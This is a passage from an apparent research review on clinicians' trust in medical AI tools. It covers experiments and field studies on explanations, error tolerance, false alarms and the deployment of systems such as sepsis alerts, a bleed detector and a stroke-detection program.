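Seven of the studies in the review measured both trust and performance, and the two often didn't change together. Explanations improved performance in three of the seven, but trust rose in one of those, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. Trust fell in a study of remote screening for strep throat, even though explanations made clinicians more accurate. In another study, optometrists given explanations trusted the AI more but diagnosed less well. Jackson and colleagues therefore want researchers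 to stop treating higher trust as the goal and to ask whether clinicians trust the advice that deserves it.

The review also includes two studies of other ways to inform clinicians. In one, on a tool that grades brain tumours, clinicians trusted the AI more after seeing figures on its performance. In the other, on suicide prevention software, teaching mental health professionals about AI didn't change their trust. One study of each kind isn't enough to be sure, but the results suggest that evidence of reliability may increase trust more than a general understanding of AI does.

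### Ten clinicians and 65 scans

Nicolson and colleagues studied ten clinicians, far fewer than Jackson's review required for inclusion. The nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician each estimated gestational age from the same 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads in three stages. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimates in the second, and saw both its estimates and its explanations in the third. At least a day passed between stages. Sonographers normally calculate gestational age from measurements, so none of the participants had trained to judge it by eye.

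| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's two-week range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimates clearly helped. Adding explanations produced a statistically significant change only in participants' confidence, which may have risen simply because they were seeing the same images for the third time. If anything, trust fell, as average agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a change that was close to statistical significance.

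These participants had good reason to rely on the model more, since its average error was 9.4 days and theirs was 14.3. Yet the explanations didn't measurably increase reliance, and even in the third stage under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

Individual responses varied widely, with six participants doing better with explanations and four doing worse. One participant's answers fell within the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and that person's average error dropped by 7.1 days. Another participant's share fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its predictions.

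A sample of ten people is enough to show that explanations affect people differently, but too small to estimate the average effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the individual results runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. Explanations are therefore unlikely to have helped as much as the AI's estimates, which cut the error by 7.8 days, but they could have been moderately useful or slightly harmful. Some of the variation between people may also be noise, because anyone who makes 65 estimates twice will differ somewhat between attempts. The experiment had no group that repeated the second stage without explanations, which would have shown how large that difference is.

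Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations, but with ten participants they could have detected only a very strong predictor. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. The correlation was 0.74, but in a group this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

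### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants' trust fell because the explanations did not match the way sonographers reason. Sonographers use measurements and anatomical landmarks, whereas the model compared patches of one image with patches of others. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before, and one complained that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image".

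In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested a program that explained its diagnoses by naming the features dermatologists themselves use to tell melanomas from harmless moles and marking them on the image. Compared with the program's diagnosis alone, these explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the program and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Accuracy did rise slightly in the group's 2025 experiment.

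A small British study also links trust to whether the AI seems to reason as the clinician does. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses. The radiographers usually agreed with the AI about whether something was wrong, but much less often about where. In 46% of their judgements on abnormal examinations, they entirely rejected the location shown on the AI's heat map. Their trust correlated more strongly with agreement about the heat map (0.5 to 0.6) than with agreement about the diagnosis (0.3 to 0.4). When the heat map highlights healthy bone, a radiographer has reason to suspect that even a correct diagnosis was reached by chance.

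Trust and reliance did not match here either. Only two of the radiographers said the heat map and the diagnosis together would change their minds.

Matching clinicians' reasoning therefore seems to matter for trust, although the melanoma and ultrasound experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Dermatologists, for example, were doing a task they had trained for. It's less clear whether the match leads to better decisions. A familiar explanation is easier to check, because a dermatologist can recognise an irregular border and see whether the mole has one. It's also easier to believe, and the written reasons that misled lay people in the experiments by Xu and colleagues used ordinary dermatological signs. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to attach familiar and unfamiliar explanations to both right and wrong diagnoses, and record how often clinicians followed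 each.

### Who gives the advice and who receives it

Clinicians' opinion of advice depends partly on where they think it came from. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever source the physicians believed it had, so the radiologists' scepticism about AI didn't make them noticeably safer.

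The same group's next experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), varied both the label and whether the advice came with marks on the image. This time physicians rated advice more highly when they thought it came from an AI, so the distrust in the first experiment may not be a settled attitude. Physicians were most accurate with marked advice that carried the AI label, and those who weren't radiologists gained the most. But all the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it more would have raised their accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that the marks helped physicians tell good advice from bad.

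Experts tend to be warier of AI than non-experts. In four of the five studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that compared attitudes, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful. The results on performance were less consistent. Nine studies found similar benefits for both groups, six found larger benefits for non-experts, and two found larger benefits for experts.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations may also be a poor guide to how the explanations affect their decisions. Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI's suggestions influenced the doses, but adding a simple list of the factors behind a suggestion did not increase its influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate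 with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions.

This does not necessarily conflict with the ultrasound experiment, where people who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. Nicolson and colleagues compared perceived usefulness with accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues compared it with influence on a dose that had no agreed right answer. The larger study is the better reason for caution about surveys in which clinicians ask for explanations, because a doctor can value an explanation that doesn't change what they do.

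Some clinicians would benefit from relying on AI more. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, largely because they gave it too little weight relative to their own judgement. An explanation that simply increased their reliance on the AI might have helped, but the study didn't test explanations.

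### The evidence for a collapse in trust

The most direct test of the clinicians' claim would show them an AI making a mistake, explain the mistake to only some of them, and observe what they all did next. Hardly any research comes close to this. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, only one followed clinicians' use of an AI over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

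In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. They write that studies have documented trust collapsing after AI errors even when performance stayed "within expected bounds", but neither of the two experiments they cite supports this well.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones an AI's heat maps and diagnoses for three X-ray examinations each, drawn at random from a set of 21. On a scale from 0 to 5, trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers. Some loss of trust was reasonable, because the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues knew that it had performed well in the laboratory and badly on images from a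 hospital, and wanted to see how people would respond to a poor system.

The experiment also can't show how people react to an error they know about. With three examinations each, about five in six participants would have met at least one error, but nobody told them which answers were right. They could only notice that they disagreed with the AI. They also gave their first trust rating before seeing any of its work, so the fall in trust might only reflect the difference between what they expected and what they saw. Sixteen of the 94 never gave a final rating, which could have shifted the averages in either direction. Everyone saw the same types of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations made the fall in trust smaller.

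Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) describe the other experiment in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. They received dose recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, two of them dangerous. Doctors said they would stop the AI from giving the dose automatically for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues report no measure of how trust changed from patient to patient, so their results can't show a collapse in trust.

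Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe but didn't look significantly more at the explanations on it. They probably had little need for the explanations because the dose itself was obviously dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, supports this reading, since it describes a pilot in which doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

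Other reviews don't fill the gap in evidence on clinicians' trust after an AI error. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* includes five articles on trust after an AI error, but the findings it describes are about patients. In two of the articles, patients felt that AI can't learn from its mistakes the way people can, which would make trust in AI harder to repair.

### Pharmacists and nurses who saw the AI err

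Three recent experiments come closer. Researchers told clinicians after each case whether the AI had been right, and tracked their trust from one case to the next. The experiments involved 148 people in total, and none varied the reason given for an error.

Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, asked 30 American pharmacists to check whether photographs of filled medicine bottles showed the right drug. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each of 100 bottles. It rejected 16 correctly filled bottles and approved two that contained the wrong drug. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether it had been filled correctly and rated their trust in the AI. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the AI was.

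When the AI approved a wrong drug, trust fell more among pharmacists who had the chart than among those who didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because the chart had shown high certainty in the wrong answer. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart but fell among those with it, probably because the chart usually showed low certainty.

Pharmacists with the chart nevertheless trusted the AI more by the end. The evidence for this is weak, because Kim and colleagues tested only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would have given a *p*-value of about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session didn't differ significantly. Each pharmacist also saw only two of the most dangerous errors, so the larger falls in trust were measured from about 30 events in each group.

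The chart seems to have helped pharmacists reject wrong drugs, although it didn't improve their decisions overall. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, which covers the same project, reports that pharmacists made the correct decision 93.1% of the time with the chart and 94.2% with the AI's bare recommendation. But when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, they also rejected it in 96.1% of cases with the chart, compared with 91.8% without. Their trust in the AI fell in these same cases. A warning that the AI was unsure may have prompted them to look again at the bottle.

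The chart didn't explain why an error happened, so the experiment can't show whether pharmacists would have forgiven a mistake they understood. But it suggests that extra information can make some mistakes harder to forgive.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with the same kind of task. Among 50 pharmacists, trust changed by an average of 15.8 points on a 100-point scale after the AI was wrong, but only 3.0 points after it was right. At those rates, one mistake cancels the effect of about five correct answers, and trust falls unless the AI is right at least 84% of the time.

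This imbalance needn't ruin trust in a good system. The experimenters had picked images that lowered the AI's accuracy to about 79%, from its normal 98.5%. Normally it would make a mistake about once in 67 bottles, leaving ample time for trust to recover, although such a rare mistake might come as more of a shock. The pharmacists also became more tolerant of errors through experience, without anyone explaining them, in the sense that each further mistake moved their trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. That would add up to 8 points over 20 mistakes.

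Kim and colleagues were mainly interested in timing. In one condition, pharmacists could see the AI's answer from the start, and in another, the AI responded only if it disagreed with their decision. Trust changed by about 16 points when the AI interrupted to disagree, compared with 6 points per bottle when its answer was always visible. Much of this difference could come from the AI's errors, although interruptions may well be irritating too. About four in five interruptions were mistakes, because the pharmacists were usually right, while the always-visible answer was wrong less than a fifth of the time.

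A third experiment found a much gentler decline in trust, even though the AI's advice was wrong more than half the time. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each assessed 21 invented patients with advice that was wrong for 11 of them, and learned after every case whether the advice had been correct. Trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session, and the decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases.

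Before learning which advice was wrong, participants trusted the wrong advice about 0.8 points less than the right advice, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The panel didn't check professional licences, and the participants were not treating real patients, so staff on a ward might be more careful.

Clinicians' trust can drop sharply or barely change after errors they know about, and these experiments differ too much to show why. No study of this kind has tested whether telling clinicians the reason for an error would change their response. The best evidence is still Dzindolet's finding that students who knew why a detector might err kept relying on it, whether or not that reliance was warranted.

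The pharmacists' task would suit such a test. In 93% of its misidentifications in the 2026 experiment, the AI confused pills of the same colour and shape. Researchers could tell half the pharmacists about this weakness, leave the others to discover it, and compare how the two groups behaved after the AI made a mistake. If the informed pharmacists only reported more trust, the explanation would have made them more tolerant without improving safety. If they also checked look-alike pills more carefully and accepted the AI's advice on the rest, they would have learned when to rely on it.

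## How clinicians treat errors in systems they use at work

The pharmacists who lost trust in an AI after its mistakes were checking photographs, so no patient could have been harmed. Hospital staff may use the same program for years. They see its errors repeatedly, hear what colleagues think of it, and have to deal with every alert during a busy shift, when a patient could be harmed. Field studies capture all of these influences but can't separate their effects. Hospitals usually introduce a tool together with training, new duties and an enthusiastic team, and there is no identical ward without them for comparison. A field study can therefore show that clinicians tolerate a system's errors, but it can usually only suggest why.

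Clinicians may tolerate a system's errors because it explains its outputs. They may also have learned where it fails, seen it tested on their own hospital's patients, been able to overrule it, or found that its errors caused them little trouble.

### A bleed detector that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm

Radiologists in the teleradiology service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs read scans remotely. A program called CINA marks suspected bleeding on their head CT scans. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to CINA in routine work.

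| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my interpretation | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
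| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% |

Del Gaizo gives no response rate, so radiologists with complaints may be over-represented. Respondents who didn't agree with a statement include people who were neutral about it.

*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) compared the program's results with radiologists' reports on about 58,000 scans from the same service. In every 1,000 scans, about 27 showed a bleed. The program found 20 of these, missed 7 and raised 77 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five was right. The radiologists had good reason to complain about false alarms. But only a third of them agreed that the program finds most bleeds, when it found three quarters. Having to dismiss so many false alarms may have made them judge the rest of its performance more harshly.

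The time radiologists lose to false alarms is a separate question from how far they trust the program. Scans without a bleed took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read if the program had falsely flagged them and 8 minutes 38 seconds if it hadn't. With 77 false alarms per 1,000 scans, the extra 62 seconds each adds up to about 80 minutes, or roughly 1% of the total reading time. The false alarms may not have caused all of this extra time. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, link them to image artefacts, calcium deposits, strokes and the after-effects of surgery, and scans with these features might take longer to read anyway. But the reading times may not include all the work that false alarms create for colleagues. One radiologist in the survey complained of frequent requests for a consultation.

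Almost none of the radiologists trusted the program when it contradicted them, and a rough calculation suggests they were right. Suppose radiologists working alone overlook 5% of bleeds, and the program catches three quarters of those, as it does of bleeds in general. In 1,000 scans, it would then correctly flag about one bleed that the radiologist had overlooked and raise 77 false alarms. An alarm that contradicts the radiologist would therefore be wrong almost 99% of the time. Checking these alarms could still be worthwhile, because 80 minutes of checking would find one bleed that the radiologist had missed.

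Nobody knows how many overlooked bleeds the program finds, because the accuracy study treated the radiologist's report as correct. If a radiologist wrongly dismissed a correct alarm, the study counted that alarm as false.

In the survey's free-text comments, many radiologists attributed the false alarms to calcium deposits, streaks in the image, patient movement and artefacts near the skull. They knew a lot about where the program fails, yet fewer than one in five found its false alarms acceptable. This suggests that understanding a system's errors isn't enough to make people tolerate them, although the survey didn't compare radiologists who knew the pattern with others who didn't. Knowing the pattern may help radiologists dismiss each false alarm faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of alarms.

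Twelve of the 23 specialists in brain imaging said that the time lost outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. Specialists probably overlook fewer bleeds, so the system would catch fewer missed bleeds for them while raising just as many false alarms.

Only four of the 65 said they look less carefully at a scan after the program has marked it clear. These self-reports may be too optimistic, since false all-clears made radiologists miss far more abnormalities in Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment.

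### Four false alarms in a month

A hospital can withdraw a program even when its false alarms take up very little time. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks for blocked arteries in patients with a suspected stroke. One emergency department used it on 48 patients over 27 days in September 2021. It identified both patients who had a blockage and raised about four false alarms. Radiologists thought it was inaccurate, and the hospital withdrew it.

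The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of the program's alarms were right, but at this hospital only 33% were. The program hadn't become worse at reading scans. Between 45% and 62% of the patients in the manufacturer's tests had a blockage, compared with about 4% of the patients here. The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common the condition is:

share of correct alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

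If a system has 100% sensitivity and 92% specificity, about 93% of its alarms are correct when half the patients have a blockage, but only about 35% are correct when 4.1% do.

The radiologists more likely felt misled than overwhelmed by four false alarms in a month, because they had expected nearly every alarm to be right. Scaringi and colleagues recommend telling radiologists in advance what share of alarms will be false at their own hospital. Radiologists could then judge the program's reliability without knowing how it reads a scan. The idea is sensible, but the hospital didn't test whether it would have kept the program in use, and two patients with blockages are too few to establish that the program rarely misses one.

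### Sepsis alerts that staff kept answering

Sepsis Watch, the program from the philosophical argument about speed and accuracy, was no more precise than the bleed detector. Only about 20% of the patients it classed as high-risk had sepsis. Yet the emergency department at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina kept using it throughout a six-month pilot.

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built and introduced a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis. They did not try to explain individual risk scores. Experts often disagree about who has sepsis, so it was unclear what a good explanation would look like. Sendak and colleagues also point out that doctors rely on blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results, because they know how accurate the tests are and that they are regulated.

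The team gave staff other reasons to trust the system. It trained the model on the hospital's own records and compared it with other methods there. For three months before launch, the system ran without affecting care while four clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. The team presented the system's failures as well as its successes at staff meetings. It also agreed targets with clinicians and discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve.

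Staff received a one-page sheet, modelled on a drug label, warning that the model's high scores come without reasons, that nobody had tested it in intensive care, and that it might be less accurate when a patient develops sepsis more than once during a long stay. They therefore had evidence of the model's reliability and a rough idea of when it might be wrong, but no explanations of individual scores.

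The hospital also made false alarms easier to bear. An earlier sepsis alert had appeared on doctors' screens more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications. Sepsis Watch instead sends alerts to a tablet monitored by specially trained nurses, who phone the emergency physician about high-risk patients. The physician decides whether to treat, so a false alarm takes up a short conversation and leads to unnecessary treatment only if the physician agrees with it.

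Sendak and colleagues also observed that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted with experience, while the nurses learned to interpret its scores in light of other information about the patient. A later interview study, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, found that the nurses liked the tool's design. To reduce the mental effort of using it, its developers had replaced a continuous risk score with three coloured categories, which showed staff less of what the model had calculated.

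Sendak and colleagues were describing their own project, and staff can keep using a system that doesn't help patients. But their account shows that a hospital can introduce an opaque system with many false alarms without provoking the reaction the bleed detector did.

### A system whose users misunderstood it

Another sepsis program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), did offer local explanations. Its page listed the measurements behind an alert and starred the most important ones. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States.

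None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's old alert had done, but it had learned complex combinations of risk factors from patients' records. They still used it. They doubted that knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the starred measurements. Clinicians interviewed about hypothetical tools often ask for explanations, but these clinicians, who already had explanations, hardly mentioned them as a reason for trust.

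Clinicians talked about watching how the system behaved with different kinds of patients, and about recommendations from colleagues and heads of department. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. Staff could also question the developers and ask them to adjust the alerts' sensitivity.

All the clinicians could overrule TREWS, and many stressed that they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. At their request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, which a doctor could check at the bedside. The delay meant less early warning but made wrong alerts easier to recognise. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, the answers included clinical trial evidence and seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

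Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of them. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, leaving about 17,400 unconfirmed. Clinicians therefore tolerated unconfirmed alerts on a large scale, in the behavioural sense that they kept evaluating them. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by the records company Epic. The commentary attributes much of the difference to nurses and doctors having helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support that hospitals gave them.

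| System | Share of alerts that were right | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke program | 33% | The hospital withdrew it within a month |
| Bleed detector | 21% | 29% of surveyed radiologists would recommend keeping it |
| Sepsis Watch | 20% | Staff used it throughout a six-month pilot |
| TREWS | 38% of evaluated alerts | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts over two years |

The share of correct alerts can't explain this pattern by itself. One possible reason is that the sepsis programs replaced alerts that staff already disliked. Every clinician whom Henry and colleagues interviewed preferred TREWS to its predecessor. Del Gaizo mentions no earlier alarm that the bleed detector replaced, so the radiologists may have experienced each false alarm as new work. Both sepsis programs also helped staff keep track of treatment, and Sendak and colleagues say that clinicians at Duke had blamed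 poor sepsis care mostly on a lack of follow-up, not on late detection. A nurse who uses the program all day to follow patients' treatment has a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on how often the alerts are right.

Henry and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because some of them helped develop TREWS and the affiliations on their paper include the company Bayesian Health. At a single hospital where adoption was unusually high, they interviewed only people who used the system and agreed to talk about it.

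### Three departments with opaque tools

Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) avoided one weakness of these comparisons by studying radiologists at one large American hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating a child's age from the bones. In all three, the tools' results often contradicted the radiologists' first opinion without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

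Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer took the AI's results into account regularly. They put effort into questioning each result and relating it to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results had little effect on their final decisions.

Since none of the tools gave reasons, a lack of explanations can't account for the difference between the departments. The lung radiologists made up for the missing explanations by investigating the results themselves. A department that wants staff to do this has to give them time, and they need evidence they can examine, such as a scan. But the tools and tasks also differed, so the study can't show that the other two departments would have benefited from the same approach. A radiologist who can reliably judge a child's bone age alone may be right not to spend ten minutes examining a tool's estimate.

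### When clinicians can see the reasons

AICare, a system in use at Chinese hospitals, explains its predictions in detail. It predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. Its screen charts the patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. A DeepSeek language model adds a written summary with advice.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested the copilot, AICare, with 13 kidney staff and trainees and three obstetricians. Each participant assessed ten real past patients in a quiet office, five with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the records. Some of AICare's predictions were wrong, and nobody told the participants which. Although the system was already in use on the wards, the sessions were closer to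 an experiment than to an ordinary working day.

In interviews with nine of the participants, AICare's explanations prompted some useful reflection when they made medical sense. A kidney doctor who normally concentrated on albumin and potassium saw that AICare gave weight to sodium and a hormone that controls calcium, and said that this "opened up my thinking" and would prompt a look at the research. Explanations that didn't make sense led to distrust. A chief physician distrusted the system after it emphasised a blood marker that seemed irrelevant to the patient. Another said, "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it," after noticing that the written summary mentioned a digestive disease that the patient's record showed as absent.

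Zhu and colleagues conclude that transparency can build trust or quickly destroy it. The remarks fit this conclusion, but each comes from only one or two people. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, at the end, so the study did not measure any fall in trust. Zhu and colleagues also didn't report whether the bad reasons tended to accompany wrong predictions. In the digestive disease case, one model calculated the risk and another wrote the summary, so the mistake in the summary was not evidence that the risk was wrong.

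There is little evidence that the participants became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for eight staff at one hospital, who were right about 29 of 40 patients with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. The five seniors gave six more correct answers with AICare, while the three juniors gave two fewer. Across all 16 participants, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, a statistically significant increase. If clinicians become more confident without becoming more accurate, errors in routine work could be harder to catch.

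Senior clinicians also examined AICare's explanations more closely. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine seniors inspected individual points on the risk chart more than three times as often as the three juniors. If this holds more widely, junior clinicians are the least likely to check an explanation, even though they most need to. Clinicians also disagreed about the written summaries. One obstetrician likened them to a quick consultation note, while a chief physician called them boilerplate.

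### Explanations for disagreements

Busy clinicians may not want a reason for every output. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The interviewees saw a mock-up, with three hypothetical patients, of a tool that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. One participant would open the explanation only if the prediction differed from their own view. Wu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern, but they illustrate it with only that one person, who was imagining a working system. That participant's preference does match what the senior intensive care clinicians in Australia said.

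Reading an AI's explanations only when they disagree with it is quite an efficient way for clinicians to save time. Suppose an AI and a clinician answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients. The AI is wrong about 100, the clinician is wrong about 150, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 220 patients, and by reading only those explanations the clinician would see 85 of the AI's 100 errors explained. Both are wrong about the other 15 patients, so they agree and the clinician would see no reason to read the explanations. If the two tended to make the same mistakes and were both wrong about 50 patients, the clinician would leave half of the AI's errors unexamined.

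Some of the HIV staff wanted explanations for a different purpose, to help them decide what to do for the patient. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, the clinic could deal with that first. But the mock-up's explanations showed which facts had changed the model's prediction, and those may not be what makes treatment fail. Staff could therefore choose the wrong remedy even if the explanation described the model accurately.

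Another participant distrusted AI in general but was willing to adopt the tool after using it alongside normal practice and seeing that it helped. This kind of small-scale local validation would let a clinician discover the tool's errors before relying on it.

### Trust within limits

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes how trust developed over a single session. Five psychologists at a Danish online clinic used invented patients to try out a model that suggests which of four treatments an applicant needs. They began with some hope that it would save time, then tried to follow its reasoning, considered the risks, and finally decided when they would rely on it.

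The explanations did some good. One invented patient had low scores on every questionnaire but had ticked a box reporting a phobia, which several psychologists overlooked until the model's output drew their attention to it. After disagreeing with the model about this kind of case, one psychologist said that the disagreement didn't reduce their trust in it. Kelly and colleagues describe trust in such moments as suspended rather than withdrawn. That is a form of error tolerance, but nobody had told the psychologists whether they or the model had been right, so it isn't clear that the model had made an error.

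The psychologists seem to have trusted the model more because it agreed with them than because of anything they could verify. One of them saw the risk, saying that the model agreed with them but "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The group wanted figures on the model's validity before using it with real applicants.

They also set limits according to how much harm an error could do. They would let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, where a psychologist would notice a mistake, but one of them objected to letting it turn anyone away. They wanted a check for suicide risk, and most wanted the model to take account of what applicants write in their own words, which it couldn't read. Even the safer error, an unnecessary interview, could hurt applicants. One psychologist described applicants who open up for an hour and then learn that the clinic can't help them,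 for a reason they had already given on the form.
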